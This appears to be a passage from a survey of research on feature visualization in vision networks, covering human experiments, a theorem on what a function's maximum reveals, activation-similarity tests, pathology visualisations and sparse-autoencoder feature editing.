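Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images isolate what activates a unit, whereas a photograph also shows whatever usually accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim, again on hidden units of Inception V1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where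 it lowered it least. Participants saw nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought activated it more strongly.

Fifty people, recruited online, took part in each condition. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
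| Choose a photograph, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| Choose a covered copy, 50 people per condition | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In this task, photographs no longer had an advantage over synthetic images. Participants were about equally accurate with either kind, with a mix of the two, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the other participants.

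Reference images of any kind added little to what people could guess without them. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy in which it covered the more uniform area.

The result doesn't prove that synthetic images lack precise information. A large square can cover several features at once, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. The task may also have limited how well people could do, since even the blurred photographs, which indicated the important patch, didn't help more than the others.

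### Larger and newer networks

A larger network has more units, so each might specialise in one thing and be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with the task of choosing between two photographs. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images. The experiment covered 767 hidden units, and more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

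No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. People did somewhat worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than with GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, people's accuracy was lower for every network and tended to be lowest for the networks that were most accurate on ImageNet.

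The fall may partly come from the visualisation method, which its developers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two of its settings for each network but left the others unchanged. The tuning doesn't affect the results with photographs, which didn't improve with size either.

Synthetic images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more useful than those for an ordinary ResNet-50. Of the other networks, only GoogLeNet had comparably useful images. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradients. Even for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, though, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

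The scores also depended on choosing extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, keeping the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. A visualisation that helps people recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may therefore be little help in recognising others, including many that activate it strongly.

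### What the maximum of a function leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). Knowing which input gives a function, such as a class score, its highest value reveals very little about its values at other inputs, unless one already knows what sort of function it is.

Suppose that $x$ is the share of an image covered by stripes, from 0 to 1, and that two units respond as follows:

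$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$$

| Share of stripes | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fully striped image gives both units their highest value, and an image without stripes gives both their lowest. Ascent and descent could therefore produce the same two pictures for both units. But if stripes cover half of a photograph, the first unit is off and the second is at its maximum. (Each function has a flat stretch where the extreme value repeats. A very slight slope there would make the extremes unique without changing the argument.)

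Someone who sees only the two pictures and the values 0 and 1 cannot tell the units apart. Guessing 0.5 for the half-striped photograph gives an error of 0.5 for either unit, and any other guess gives a larger error for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same holds for neural networks in general. Whatever rule a person uses to interpret the pictures, for any network there is another with the same pictures for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range of the output. Knowing that the function never falls as $x$ rises, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help, since both functions above meet these conditions.

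Stronger restrictions on the function leave fewer possibilities. If it is a straight line, two points determine it. Limiting its slope also helps. The two functions above have a maximum slope of 2. If the slope can't exceed 1.5, the value for the half-striped photograph must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and if it can't exceed 1, the only possible function is $f(x) = x$. Adversarial training tends to make a network's output change less steeply, which may be one reason visualisations of such networks are more useful.

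With more than one pixel, two different linear scores can have the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the scores $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are both highest at (1, 0) and lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. If pixel values may be negative, the L2 penalty distinguishes these scores, because the class visualisation of a linear score is then proportional to its weights. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two visualisations are (1, 0) and (0, −1). This works only if the score is known to be linear, and a deep network's score is not linear.

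Some preliminary evidence suggests that more nearly linear units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step of the ascent to the next, and compared this with people's accuracy in the 2023 experiment. People tended to do better when the gradient turned less during the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had no relation to accuracy.

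The theorem concerns the worst case. People did better than chance on randomly selected units, so training must often produce units for which a visualisation is at least a rough guide. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody can yet tell in advance which units these are. Their examples of failure are very simple functions that an ordinary network could easily learn.

### Whether photographs and visualisations activate the same units

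The same researchers compared how Inception V1 processes photographs and class visualisations. If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should produce its class score through much the same units as a photograph of a cat does.

They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They then measured the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of its class. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

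In the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, and a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third, where the activations are nearest to the score the ascent had maximised. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Visualisations look unlike any photograph, so the result might arise simply because the network wasn't trained on such images. The researchers tested this with a newer set of ImageNet photographs and a set of photographs of objects from none of the ImageNet classes. In both sets, the network still responded more similarly to two photographs of the same kind of object than to a visualisation and a photograph, except in its last few layers. Unfamiliar objects alone therefore don't explain the result, although visualisations may differ much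 more from the training images than either set does.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their measurement supports a narrower claim about one network and one method. It compares activations position by position, so a cat's head in a different place counts as a difference. The head's position also varies between photographs of the same class, but these photographs probably differ less from each other than from a visualisation with heads scattered all over it. Even similar activations wouldn't prove that the signals had taken the same path.

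A high similarity would not guarantee a correct explanation either. A realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass this test even if the unit responded only to the grass. VITAL should pass almost automatically because it matches an image's internal responses to those of photographs, so it needs other tests as well.

Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead people while it behaves almost the same on photographs.

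### Class visualisations of tissue and tumours

Gustav and colleagues asked experts to identify visualisations of classes rather than of hidden units. They used a vision transformer to classify microscope images. One version distinguished nine classes of bowel tissue, such as fat, muscle and tumour, and labelled 92% of its test images correctly. Another distinguished eleven types of cancer and was right 86% of the time.

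Four pathologists independently labelled real images and class visualisations. The researchers measured the pathologists' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the nine tissue classes, kappa was 0.75 on real images and 0.31 on visualisations.

The pathologists could still identify several classes fairly consistently. The visualisations of fat had large empty bubbles with thin walls, and those of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had densely packed small nuclei. The pathologists often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around tumours, both of which have long, thin cells and stain pink.

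Agreement was much lower for the eleven cancers. The pathologists labelled some visualisations of breast cancer as kidney cancer and some of lymphoma as sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue. The visualisations of several cancers that arise in glands showed the same glandular structures. The pathologists had also agreed less on real images of the cancers than on those of the tissue classes.

Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to real similarities between the classes. This can explain why some classes were harder than others, but not why agreement on the same nine tissue classes fell from 0.75 to 0.31. The visualisations must have lost or distorted features that the pathologists rely on.

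The researchers also grouped similar responses to real tissue in one of the network's middle layers, averaged each group, and synthesised an image whose response matched the average. Kappa for these images was 0.58, which suggests that matching responses to real tissue gives more recognisable images than maximising a class score. The comparison is rough because the images came from a different layer and some mixed several classes.

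Agreement among pathologists also doesn't show that the images accurately represent what the network uses. Four pathologists could recognise a picture of fat because it contains the features they look for, even if the network relies partly on something else, such as colour. The researchers describe the images as exploratory summaries, not causal explanations.

### From a picture to a test

Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using visualisations to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. If the visualisation for the class "boat" is full of water, that is a reason to suspect that the network uses water to recognise boats. Testing the network on photographs of boats on land, or of boats with the water painted over, can then show whether it does.

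*SALVE* combines visualisation with such an intervention, on features found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. One reason for using it is that a single hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things. In *SALVE*, the autoencoder minimises

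$$\lVert A - \hat A\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\lVert Z\rVert_1$$

where $A$ holds the original activations, $\hat A$ the reconstructed ones and $Z$ the strengths of the features. The second term adds up the absolute strengths, which encourages most of them to stay near zero.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. The autoencoder took as input the 512 activations just before the class scores. Most classes had one dominant feature. Gradient ascent on the feature for "golf ball" started from noise, formed circular shapes, and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. An adaptation of Grad-CAM marked the parts of real photographs that activated each feature.

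To find out whether the network depended on a feature, the next step was to weaken its influence on the class scores. If $w_j$ is the weight that connects activation $j$ to a class, and $c_j$ measures how strongly the feature contributes to that activation, the edited weight is

$$w_j' = w_j\,\max\big(0,\;1 - \alpha|c_j|\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a class has the weights (2, 1) and a photograph produces the activations (3, 4), for a score of 10. If the feature contributes 0.9 to the first activation and 0.1 to the second, then with $\alpha = 1$ the weights become (0.2, 0.9) and the score falls to 4.2.

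Weakening the dominant feature for "church" reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. The network changed its label for a photograph of both a church and a golf ball from "church" to "golf ball". The edits had larger side effects on a dataset with 100 classes, which share more features.

One of the weaker features responded to tower shapes, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network can also recognise a church by other cues, such as stained glass. Even a clear picture of a tower could not have shown this difference.

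*SALVE* also cites work that uses sparse autoencoders to control the images that diffusion models generate. In these models too, changing a feature and observing the output tests what the feature does.

These edits don't test the synthesised picture for "golf ball", because they use the feature's contributions to the activations and would have had the same effect even if the picture had been misleading. Testing the picture would require smoothing away the dimples in photographs of golf balls, or adding dimples to other round objects, and measuring whether the feature's activation changes as expected from the picture.
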